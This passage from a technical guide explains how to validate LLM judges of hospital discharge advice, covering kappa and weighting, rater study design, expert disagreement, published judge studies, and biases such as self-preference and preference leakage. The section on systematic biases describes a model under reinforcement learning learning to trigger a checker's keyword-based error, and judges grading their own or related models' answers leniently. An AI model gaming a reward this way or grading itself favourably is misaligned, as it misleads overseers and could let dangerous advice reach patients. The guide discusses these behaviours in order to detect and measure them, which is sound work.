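where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s rank in the human's scores and its rank in the judge's. It suits scores that serve only to put things in order, such as deciding which drafts clinicians should read first.

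Suppose clinicians score four drafts 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so every $d_i$ is zero and the correlation is 1, although the judge scores every draft one point higher than the clinicians do. If the hospital releases drafts that the judge scores at least 3, it will release one that clinicians scored 2. Ordinary kappa is −0.23, but weighted kappa with squared differences is 0.71, so even a weighted coefficient can be high for a consistently lenient judge.

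*Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 judges had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those also reached the top tier when the researchers compared the judges' kappas with those between human raters.

A judge can also be lenient on one criterion and not another. The judge that Pakull and colleagues selected for scoring summaries of clinical reports rated accuracy too high far more often than too low, a difference of 64 percentage points. It rated thoroughness too low more often than too high. Averaging the two criteria would hide part of each error.

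### Designing a rating study

These formulas cannot correct for badly collected ratings. For discharge advice, the raters should be clinicians who regularly discharge such patients, with a pharmacist to check the doses. None of them should have helped build the pipeline or write the judge's prompt. Pakull and colleagues used only experts in the relevant specialty because earlier research had found that judge models agree more closely with laypeople than with experts.

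At least two clinicians should rate each draft without seeing each other's ratings. The hospital can then compare the judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. It also needs a way to choose a final rating when the clinicians disagree.

The raters should not see the judge's verdict. A clinician who knows that the judge passed a draft may read it less carefully, and the agreement would partly measure the judge's influence. Raters also should not know whether the teacher model, the student model or a colleague wrote the draft, since they may expect more of one than of another. The hospital can remove the verdicts and authors' names and shuffle the drafts.

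The hospital should also finish the rubric before rating begins. It can test the wording on practice drafts, but these should not count towards the results. If it rewrites the rubric or the judge's prompt after seeing where the judge and clinicians disagree, it needs new drafts to measure agreement. Each rubric question should cover one thing, such as whether every dose is correct or whether a necessary warning is missing.

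A judge given the same written rules as the raters may still apply them differently. Pakull and colleagues added rules from the raters' training codebook to the judges' prompts, which moved every model's scores on the scoring tasks further from the experts'. Example judgements helped most models on those tasks, but no kind of prompt improved any model on every type of task.

**Oversampling rare failures.** A random sample of 500 drafts would contain about 40 dangerous ones, and the judge would have missed about ten of them, which is too few to estimate its miss rate well. The hospital could instead have clinicians read 300 of the 1,060 drafts that the judge rejected and 900 of the 8,940 that it passed. They would find about 170 dangerous drafts in the first group and 20 in the second.

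A simple count would suggest that the judge catches 170 out of 190 dangerous drafts, or 89%. This is far too high, because the clinicians read 28% of the rejected drafts but only 10% of the passed ones. To correct for this, the hospital should give each draft a weight equal to the number of drafts it represents:

| Judge's verdict | Drafts in total | Drafts read | Weight | Dangerous drafts found | Estimated total |
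|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,060 | 300 | 3.53 | 170 | 600 |
| Passed | 8,940 | 900 | 9.93 | 20 | 199 |

The weighted estimate is 600 / (600 + 199) = 75%, the correct figure. Percent agreement and kappa need the same weights.

Weighting removes the distortion, but the estimate is still uncertain because the sample contains only 20 missed drafts. The true share of dangerous drafts that the judge catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 83%. The hospital can narrow this range by reading more of the passed drafts that are most likely to be dangerous. For example, the 175 passed drafts on the rare condition described earlier contain 42 of the judge's 200 misses. If clinicians read all 175, each has a weight of 1.

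Reporting agreement for each criterion and group can reveal differences that an overall figure hides. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judge models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for whether a reply embellished to 0.97 for whether it lacked a referral. A hospital that relied on the overall figure might trust the judges on a criterion where their agreement with the human consensus was only fair.

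Agreement can vary as much between patient groups as between criteria. Among the 200 drafts on the rare condition, the judge agrees with clinicians on 75.5% and its kappa is 0.30, about half the overall value. The hospital should specify which patient groups it will report on before collecting ratings, and make sure the sample includes enough drafts for each.

### Reviews of judges in healthcare

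Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published from January 2023 to February 2026. They summarised how well the judges agreed with experts where studies reported one of three common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

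The medians for agreement and kappa are surprisingly close, but they come from different sets of studies. One study that reported both found 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, the lowest in the table. This study is the closest match to the hospital's task, because its judge assessed educational conversations with patients and personalised discharge summaries.

Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics and lower on subjective ones, such as counselling. It also sometimes varied sharply within one study. One judge had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when researchers had altered them. Another agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

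Li, Li and colleagues recorded whether each study had compared its judge with experts, but they don't report how many had. The table covers at most 36 of the 134 studies (27%), and fewer if any study appears twice. The rest include studies that never tested their judge and may include others that tested it with a different measure, such as accuracy.

The summary probably looks too favourable because some results are missing from it. Researchers who find poor agreement may change the prompt or the judge until it improves, and report only the final version. Others may drop the judge without publishing the result. The review also searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge", so it could miss papers that used a judge only to grade a product, whose authors had less reason to test the judge. The median kappa of 0.78 therefore shows what some researchers achieved on tasks they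 chose, and isn't a reasonable forecast for a judge that nobody has tested on discharge advice.

A smaller review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found that 13 of 49 studies involved no human experts. The other 36 involved a median of three experts, and in some of those studies the experts only looked over a sample of the judge's output afterwards. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, and only one checked for differences by race, gender or socioeconomic status.

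Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a judge and the model it grades may share gaps in knowledge, and that agreement measures can't distinguish this from accurate grading. This is true of agreement between two models. Independent clinicians can expose a shared error, but only if the sample contains it and they recognise it. Three experts who grade a few dozen typical answers may never see a wrong dose for a rare drug.

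### Ten German physicians and nine judges

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more thorough comparisons of judge models with human raters. Five language models each filled in a missing term in 3,800 German medical exam questions. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten rated the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth decided when they could not settle an answer. Nine judge models then marked the same answers using the same criteria.

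On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. To get a fairer standard for the judges, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten physicians, and the weakest had 0.327.

The best judge's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.619 to 0.754, so the judge could be as good as a typical physician on this task or clearly worse. Philipp and colleagues point out that overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* gives the same warning about a judge whose results were close to physicians' on patients' questions about surgery.

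**Favouring related models.** Five of the judges had also written answers. The researchers compared the marks each gave its own answers with the marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five were more favourable to themselves, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, a small Qwen model, was 4.4 points stricter. Judges also favoured answers by another model from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

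All the judges marked the same answers, so a model can't have scored higher just because its answers were better. The comparison shows only relative leniency, since the judges from other families also made mistakes. Still, the two best answering models were 9.4 points apart by the physicians' marks, so a bias of this size could reverse their order. Overall kappa can be high despite this bias, so a hospital whose judge is related to its student should separately measure how lenient the judge is on that student's drafts.

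Physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never did. When a clinician abstains, the hospital knows that someone else should look at the draft, but these judges almost never gave that signal.

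Abstaining more often helps only if a judge abstains on answers it would otherwise get wrong. The two judges that abstained most, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, agreed least with the physicians, and one of them abstained most often on the easiest questions. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so the physicians' kappa covers only answers they felt able to mark, while the best judge had to mark everything. The hospital should therefore report how many drafts a judge declined to mark along with its agreement on the rest, and check whether the declined drafts contain more errors.

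The study's sampling limits how far its figures apply. Philipp and colleagues chose four-fifths of the questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, and they did not reweight the results to represent the full pool of 26,598 questions. The physicians were also co-authors of the study. Most importantly for the hospital, each answer was a single term, and both the physicians and the judges could see a reference answer. A page of discharge advice has no such reference and gives a judge many more places to miss an error.

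## What to do when human experts disagree

The agreement formulas in the previous section take the human labels as given. But clinicians often disagree about discharge advice, and a judge that contradicts the majority of a panel may have missed a danger or may just agree with the minority. How the hospital should handle a disagreement depends on what caused it.

### Three causes of disagreement

Sometimes clinicians disagree because one of them has made a mistake. For example, a draft says 50 mg where the record says 5 mg, and four clinicians notice but a fifth does not. Adding raters and taking the majority vote helps with this kind of error. If each of five clinicians independently misses it 10% of the time, a majority will miss it less than 1% of the time.

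The rubric may also be ambiguous. Suppose one question is whether a draft contains all the necessary warnings, and a draft for a surgical patient includes the advice to call "if you feel unwell". One clinician accepts this as a warning about fever, while another wants the draft to mention fever by name. They agree about what the patient needs but interpret the question differently. The hospital can settle this by rewriting the question, but not by adding raters.

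Clinicians can also read a draft carefully, interpret the question the same way and still disagree. Some would tell a patient who is vomiting to pause certain blood-pressure tablets to protect the kidneys, while others would worry that the patient might never restart them. A majority vote shows only which view is more common on that panel. If 60% of the hospital's clinicians would call the draft dangerous, a random panel of five would still pass it about one time in three.

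The hospital can't tell from the labels alone why clinicians disagree. It can ask for a one-line reason with every rating, and mix a few earlier drafts in with new ones some weeks later. A clinician who rates the same draft differently the second time was probably careless or undecided. Once all the independent ratings are in, the clinicians who disagreed can discuss the draft. They will usually settle a misread dose in seconds, but may still disagree about blood-pressure tablets after they understand each other's reasons.

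### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five clinicians rate two drafts, and the hospital compares two judges with the majority:

| Draft | Clinicians' ratings | Majority label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to pause blood-pressure tablets | 3 dangerous, 2 acceptable | Dangerous | Acceptable | Dangerous |
| Tenfold overdose | 5 dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous | Acceptable |

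Both drafts get the same label, so each judge is right once and wrong once. Where judge A differs from the label, two of the five clinicians agree with it, but judge B passed an overdose that all five rejected. Judge A's answers match seven of the ten individual ratings, and judge B's match three.

Counting individual ratings is better here, but in a 4–1 vote, the one dissenter may still be the pharmacist who noticed an overdose that the others missed. The hospital should read the reason for a lone "dangerous" rating before discounting it as a minority opinion.

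### When more than one answer is defensible

A clinician who ticks "acceptable" may be certain, or may think "dangerous" would be just as reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for items on which a rater could consider several answers correct. Most rating studies force raters to choose one answer. People and models may then resolve the same doubt differently, which can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

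Suppose that, of 100 drafts, 60 are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly dangerous and 20 could reasonably get either label. When forced to choose, the clinicians mark these last 20 "acceptable". The hospital, however, wants to hold back all 40 drafts that a clinician could reasonably call dangerous. Judge C rejects all 40. Judge D passes the 20 doubtful drafts and five of the clearly dangerous ones.

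| | Agreement with clinicians' single answers | Correct decisions to release or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 80% | 100% |
| Judge D | 95% | 75% |

A hospital that selected its judge by agreement would choose judge D. It could not detect the problem from the clinicians' single answers, because a tick looks the same whether the clinician was certain or undecided.

The alternative is to let raters tick every answer they consider defensible. If four of five clinicians tick "acceptable" and three tick "dangerous", the draft gets 0.8 for "acceptable" and 0.6 for "dangerous". These values can add up to more than 1. The developer asks the judge the same question several times and calculates its values in the same way. If the judge's values are 0.9 and 0.5, the squared differences from the clinicians' values add up to 0.02. The developer picks the judge with the lowest average sum over all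 drafts. The hospital can decide separately how many clinicians have to consider "dangerous" defensible before it holds back a draft.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected using single answers performed up to 31% worse than those selected using all defensible answers. The researchers measured how well judges matched people's filtering decisions or estimated how common a property such as toxicity was.

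The 31% loss is the largest the researchers found and is not typical. It also depends on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only single answers, so the researchers simulated the others under a range of possibilities. When few raters had a second defensible answer, comparing the whole spread of human answers with the judge's spread worked almost as well. A hospital that has already collected single answers could use this comparison as a fallback. It could also ask clinicians to rate about 100 drafts both ways and use the results to adjust the rest, which came close to the full method in the simulations.

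The easiest remedy is to specify how raters should handle doubtful cases. A rubric can include a "maybe" option and define exactly when to use it, or require raters to choose "dangerous" whenever they hesitate. For discharge advice, the second rule has the advantage of matching what the hospital will do with the draft.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with good ratings, the hospital has to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents the panel at least as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

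Suppose five clinicians and a judge rate 100 drafts:

1. The hospital leaves out one clinician, Dr Adams. For each draft, it calculates the share of the other four clinicians who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with Adams. If three of the four say "acceptable", the judge says "acceptable" and Adams says "dangerous", the judge scores 0.75 and Adams 0.25.
2. It counts how often each did at least as well as the other. If the judge scores higher on 12 drafts, Adams on 10, and they tie on 78, the judge's advantage probability is 0.90 (12 + 78 out of 100) and Adams's is 0.88.
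3. It tests whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than Adams's figure minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the cost of human raters, so a judge can be slightly worse than a clinician and still win.
4. It repeats these steps for the other four clinicians and corrects for having run five tests.
5. It calculates the winning rate, the share of clinicians the judge has beaten. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

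The third step is a paired t-test:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d_j = \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \rho_j^{\text{judge}}$$

The two $\rho$ values are the advantage probabilities for clinician $j$, $n$ is the number of drafts, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the difference across drafts. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the comparison with Adams gives $t$ = −2.55 and a p-value of about 0.006.

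The correction matters because each of the five tests could produce a false win. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for the overlap between tests that share most of their raters. It sorts the p-values and compares each with its own limit. For five tests at the usual 5% level, the limits are 0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.018 and 0.022. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.006, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the judge beats three of the five clinicians, rather than the four it would have beaten without the correction. The judge's winning rate is therefore 0.6, so it passes.

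To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's advantage probabilities over all the raters, which keeps more detail than the winning rate. They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompt.

The test has a serious gap for safety-critical work, because it can approve a judge that misses every dangerous draft. Suppose only two of the 100 drafts are dangerous, all five clinicians label every draft correctly, and the judge labels every draft safe without reading it. The judge ties with each clinician on 98 drafts and loses on two, so its advantage probability is 0.98 and each clinician's is 1.00. With an allowance of 0.1, $t$ is −5.7 for every clinician, and the judge gets a perfect winning rate. If eight drafts were dangerous, the judge would fail with an allowance of 0.1 but pass with 0.2.

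Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring a winning rate above 0.5 for high-stakes uses, but the judge that approves every draft would pass the test at any threshold. They also offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels. The simplest precaution is to run the test separately on 100 drafts known to be dangerous. The judge that approves everything would lose on all of them. The hospital's original judge, which misses a quarter of dangerous drafts, would also fail if the clinicians caught them all.

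Whether a judge passes also depends on who is on the panel. Careless or tired clinicians agree less with their colleagues, which makes them easier for a judge to beat, so the hospital should check its raters' consistency first.

### Sorting items by human consensus

An overall result can also combine clear cases with disputed ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, separated the two in three published tests of judges for software engineering, in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages and code readability. The researchers sorted the items by how closely the human raters agreed, then measured how closely the judge agreed with people on each group of items.

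The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, for 400 messages about code changes. Six people had graded the messages on how well each one explained the reason for the change. The judge was GPT-4.

| Spread of the six human grades | Messages | GPT-4 and the human median | Human raters with each other | One human and the median of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
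| One point | 115 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 200 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All messages | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On the disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human grades is 0.63. The human figure is 0.57 when each person is also compared with a median, and the difference is not statistically significant. The lower human figure of 0.40 is not a fair comparison because it measures agreement with a single person's grade, which is harder to agree with than a median that smooths out individual quirks. Philipp and colleagues likewise compared each physician with the majority of the other nine.

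Selecting items by human disagreement creates a second distortion. An item can be classed as disputed because one rater made a mistake, which makes the human raters look worse on the disputed items. The judge isn't affected in this way because its ratings play no part in the selection. To measure this, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and used the remaining raters to select disputed code summaries. In rating how well the summaries covered the code, the human "judge" led the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead had been similar, at 0.43 in both languages, so it isn't evidence of superhuman judgement.

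Sorting messages by how much the raters agreed inflates human agreement on the clearest messages. In a group defined by unanimous grades, human agreement is 1.00 by construction, and no judge could beat it. He and colleagues checked this by leaving each rater out of the sorting. Human agreement on the clearest messages then fell to 0.76 for explaining the reason and 0.93 for describing the change, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, GPT-4's shortfall halved and was no longer significant. A hospital that tests its judge on dangerous drafts should likewise have one group of clinicians select the drafts and another provide the human comparison.

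After these corrections, the best judge from the original test agreed with individual raters significantly less than the raters agreed with each other in eight of nine comparisons across tasks and criteria. The ninth comparison was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the older judges.

For developers who need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a judge that grades at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to the human raters as they are to each other. It gives disputed items little weight, so the most disputed half of the messages in the table contributes only 17% of the score. This weighting makes sense when the disagreement is noise, but a hospital could overlook drafts where its clinicians disagree about a danger, so it should report those drafts separately.

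### Why half the judges passed a different test

*Judge's Verdict*, a 2025 study by researchers at NVIDIA, reached a much more favourable conclusion. After the correlation check described earlier, 27 of its 54 judges passed a second test and reached the top tier. For that test, the researchers added each judge to a group of three human raters and calculated

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

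Here $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three people, while $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the people. The study calls the 23 judges with a $z$ between −1 and 1 "human-like". Another four scored above 1, which means they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The researchers call these "super-consistent" and warn that such a judge may be oversimplifying. A judge that always takes the most common view would get a high $z$.

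The size of the top tier depends on the cut-off. The tier would have contained 18 judges with a cut-off of 0.5 and 33 with a cut-off of 1.96. Three raters also provide only three pairs, which is little data for estimating a standard deviation.

The conclusions probably differ mainly because the tasks differed. In *Judge's Verdict*, people and judges compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or wrong. The human raters were professionals who had trained on model examples and completed a 350-task pilot, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. In the study by He and colleagues, the judges graded qualities such as conciseness, which have no reference answer.

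Pairs of raters also agreed strongly on how well summaries covered Java code (alpha of 0.81), but GPT-4-turbo's agreement with individual raters was only 0.56, so high human agreement alone doesn't explain the gap. A reference answer seems to help both the judge and the human raters.

The two studies also measured different things. *Judge's Verdict* counted how many of 54 judges scored, on average, within or above the human range, without separating clear items from disputed ones. He and colleagues examined whether particular judges did worse than people, and where. A judge could reach the top tier in *Judge's Verdict* and still do badly on a small group of disputed items.

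The hospital's task of checking a dose against the approved list resembles the task in *Judge's Verdict*. Deciding whether advice is clear enough for a frightened patient is closer to the task in the software study, so the hospital should expect weaker agreement on that judgment.

### Agreement on replies to people with psychosis

Medical studies of judges rarely separate the causes of disagreement, even when they report results by criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the psychosis study from the previous section, two people checked 64 chatbot replies against seven yes-or-no criteria, making 448 decisions each. Their kappa was 0.80. When they disagreed, they reviewed the case together and chose one answer, which became the standard for the judges.

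The best single judge had a kappa of 0.75 with this standard, slightly above the 0.74 of the three-judge majority vote. The majority's kappa ranged from 0.97 on missing referrals to 0.34 on embellished delusions. A referral is easy to see in the text. The embellishment criterion covers any of four behaviors (encouraging the delusion, giving advice in line with it, embellishing it or expanding on it), and the researchers think its abstract wording may explain the low kappa.

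Under another criterion in the rubric, a reply is at fault if it challenges or questions a delusion. Yet the researchers also cite clinical guidance that encourages patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. Psychiatrists could reasonably disagree about whether a gentle alternative explanation is a harmful challenge or good care.

The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so they might not have recognised such a dispute. They also discussed each disagreement until they reached one answer, which would have removed the disagreement from the standard. The kappa of 0.80 shows that two people can apply the rubric consistently, but it is weaker evidence that psychiatrists would agree with their answers. The kappas for individual criteria are also uncertain because each is based on only 64 decisions.

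### How HealthBench checked its grader

In HealthBench, the set of medical conversations on which MedPsy did well, GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets the physicians' criteria. OpenAI checked this grader, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

If a grader agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other, that is reassuring only to the extent that the doctors agreed. If two doctors gave the same answer to 60% of yes-or-no questions, a grader could match that rate by agreeing with them 60% of the time, when a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. The grader's disagreements could also be more serious even if they are equally frequent. Doctors might disagree with each other mostly about tone, while the grader disagrees with them about emergencies.

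GPT-4.1, the grader, was also one of the models OpenAI tested. The Decoder reports that it and another OpenAI model, o3, outscored physicians' own replies. GPT-4.1 was therefore grading its own answers in part of that comparison, and Philipp and colleagues found that most judges grade their own answers more leniently.

The check doesn't carry over to other graders either. The judges in the MedPsy project scored the same student from 51.3 to 74.0 on HealthBench, so they can't all have been as strict as physicians.

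A successor, HealthBench Professional, by Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), is a harder test for models. In about a third of its examples, physicians deliberately tried to make a model fail. Physicians in the relevant specialty answered every task with web access and no time limit, but a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored higher. That result compares answers, so a hospital can't use it to judge how closely a grader follows physicians when they disagree.

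### Handling disputed drafts

Suppose the hospital's five clinicians rate 300 drafts and disagree on 60. Their reasons and discussions show that 25 of the disagreements came from oversights, 15 from the rubric and 20 from real differences of judgement.

For each of the 25 oversights, the hospital can correct the label if the patient's record shows the right answer. It should also keep the original ratings, because a fair comparison with the judge has to include the clinicians' own mistakes. The 15 unclear cases need a rewritten question and new ratings from clinicians who did not take part in the discussion.

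For the 20 real differences, a senior clinician may be able to set a policy, such as telling patients to phone the ward before they pause any tablet. Raters can then check whether a draft follows the policy, which is much easier. Without a policy, the hospital should keep these drafts out of the student's training data, or the student will learn one view from some drafts and the opposite view from others. He et al. recommend that people continue to review disputed items, which for discharge advice means a clinician reads the draft before the patient does.

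The hospital also needs a way to recognise such drafts in daily use, when no panel has rated them. It can ask the judge for every defensible answer and send a draft to a clinician whenever "dangerous" is among them. The hospital can test this method on the 300 rated drafts. If the judge is certain about most of the 20 drafts that divided the clinicians, the hospital can't use the judge's certainty as a reason to skip the review.

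## Systematic biases of judge models

Agreement with clinicians shows how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. A judge that consistently favours long drafts or a familiar style is biased, and these errors do more harm than the same number of random ones.

### Why a pattern makes errors worse

Suppose a judge scores drafts out of 5, and each score is randomly about one point too high or too low. Over 400 drafts these errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically off by only 0.05. If the judge instead gives every long draft one point too many, a student that always writes long drafts will score one point too high, however many drafts the hospital tests.

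A pattern in the judge's errors also affects what the student learns. Suppose 200 of the 800 dangerous drafts describe calf pain in surgical patients as normal, when it can be a sign of a blood clot. A judge that misses a random quarter of dangerous drafts passes about 50 of these and 150 of the others. A judge biased toward reassuring language might pass all 200 and reject the other 600. Both judges have a specificity of 75%, but a student trained on the drafts the second judge passes gets the same wrong advice 200 times and will probably learn it as a rule.

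Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the student keeps producing whatever earned a reward. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of errors in such rewards, calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. It points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when the checker accepted every wrong answer that triggered a rule based on the word "python". When the checker accepted only half of these answers, the model did not learn to exploit the rule, and training was almost normal.

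### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a student because the student learned from text like the judge's own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways in which the teacher and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers started from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

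To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then compared the students in pairs on two sets of general questions. The three teachers also judged which answer was better in each comparison. They used small models with no earlier instruction training, because that training might have contained text from other teachers.

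The leakage score for teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%. Each student's average is then 50%, each fraction is 10 / 50, and the score is 20%.

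The table shows the average scores for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student, with GPT and Gemini models as the judges.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
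| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results should worry a hospital most. The judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model with a different name and weakened only slightly. A hospital could have this problem even with a teacher and a judge from different companies if one model was trained on the other's text, and companies rarely disclose such training.

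The score measures how differently two judges treat the same students, so it can't detect a preference that both share. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero, which could mean that neither judge was biased or that they had similar preferences. The main experiment also had no human ratings to show which judge was closer to the truth.

Leakage grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and Li, Sun and colleagues found no safe threshold. The smallest students they tested showed the most leakage, perhaps because a small model learns style more easily than substance. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on questions with several good answers, such as writing tasks. Discharge advice written by a small student is therefore at higher risk, both because the model is small and because the task has several good answers. When the teacher only ranked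 pairs of answers for training, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%.

The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' text, and did about as well as guessing when asked to identify it. The text did carry distinctive features, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes only reduced it from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

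In a separate test, Li, Sun and colleagues used comparisons that people had labelled, each including an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's text. GPT-4's mistakes favoured its student by 17.8 percentage points. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning first reduced this bias to 15.6 points, while changing the prompt and paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it the most, to 7.3 points.

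Choosing an unrelated judge from the start is simpler. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to produce the training signal and another for the final evaluation. This prevents one judge's preferences from both shaping the student and raising its final score, although the two judges may still have learned from some of the same text. Using unrelated judges may also prevent hidden traits from passing to the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* found that a judge's scores alone slightly shifted a student's preferences towards the judge's favourite animal in 18 of 46 tests, but detected no such transfer from judges in another model family.

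### Preference for its own writing and its family's

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, as most of the judges did in the German exam study. A hospital can avoid it by never letting a model grade its own answers. This precaution doesn't prevent preference leakage, because the judge is then grading a different model that has learned to write like its teacher.

A judge may favour models from its own family even without distillation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers by other models from those families. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

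As in the German exam study, a fair test has to compare different judges on the same answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge looked neutral, largely because Qwen's answers were better than Yi's. When they compared judges on the same answers, both the Qwen and Yi judges showed a bias of 7.6 points.

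Familiarity seems to explain much of the family effect. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. Distillation trains a student to assign higher probability to its teacher's text, so familiarity may also contribute to preference leakage, though the experiment did not test this.

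### Bias towards a position or a length

When a judge compares two drafts, the order can affect its choice. The test is to show each pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of drafts, seeing each pair in both orders. It chooses the same draft in both orders for 140 pairs, whichever draft is shown first for 50, and whichever is shown second for 10. Its verdict changes in 60 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. It picks the first position in 240 of the 400 comparisons (60%), so its position bias, the distance from an even split, is 0.10. Both figures matter because errors favoring the first position and errors favoring the second can cancel out in the position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.02 but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed.

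That study tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench uses human preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has objectively correct labels, and RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one. The study also repeated many of the comparisons to check whether each judge gave the same verdict every time.

| Judge | Agreement with itself on repeats (1 is perfect) | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
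|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.88 |

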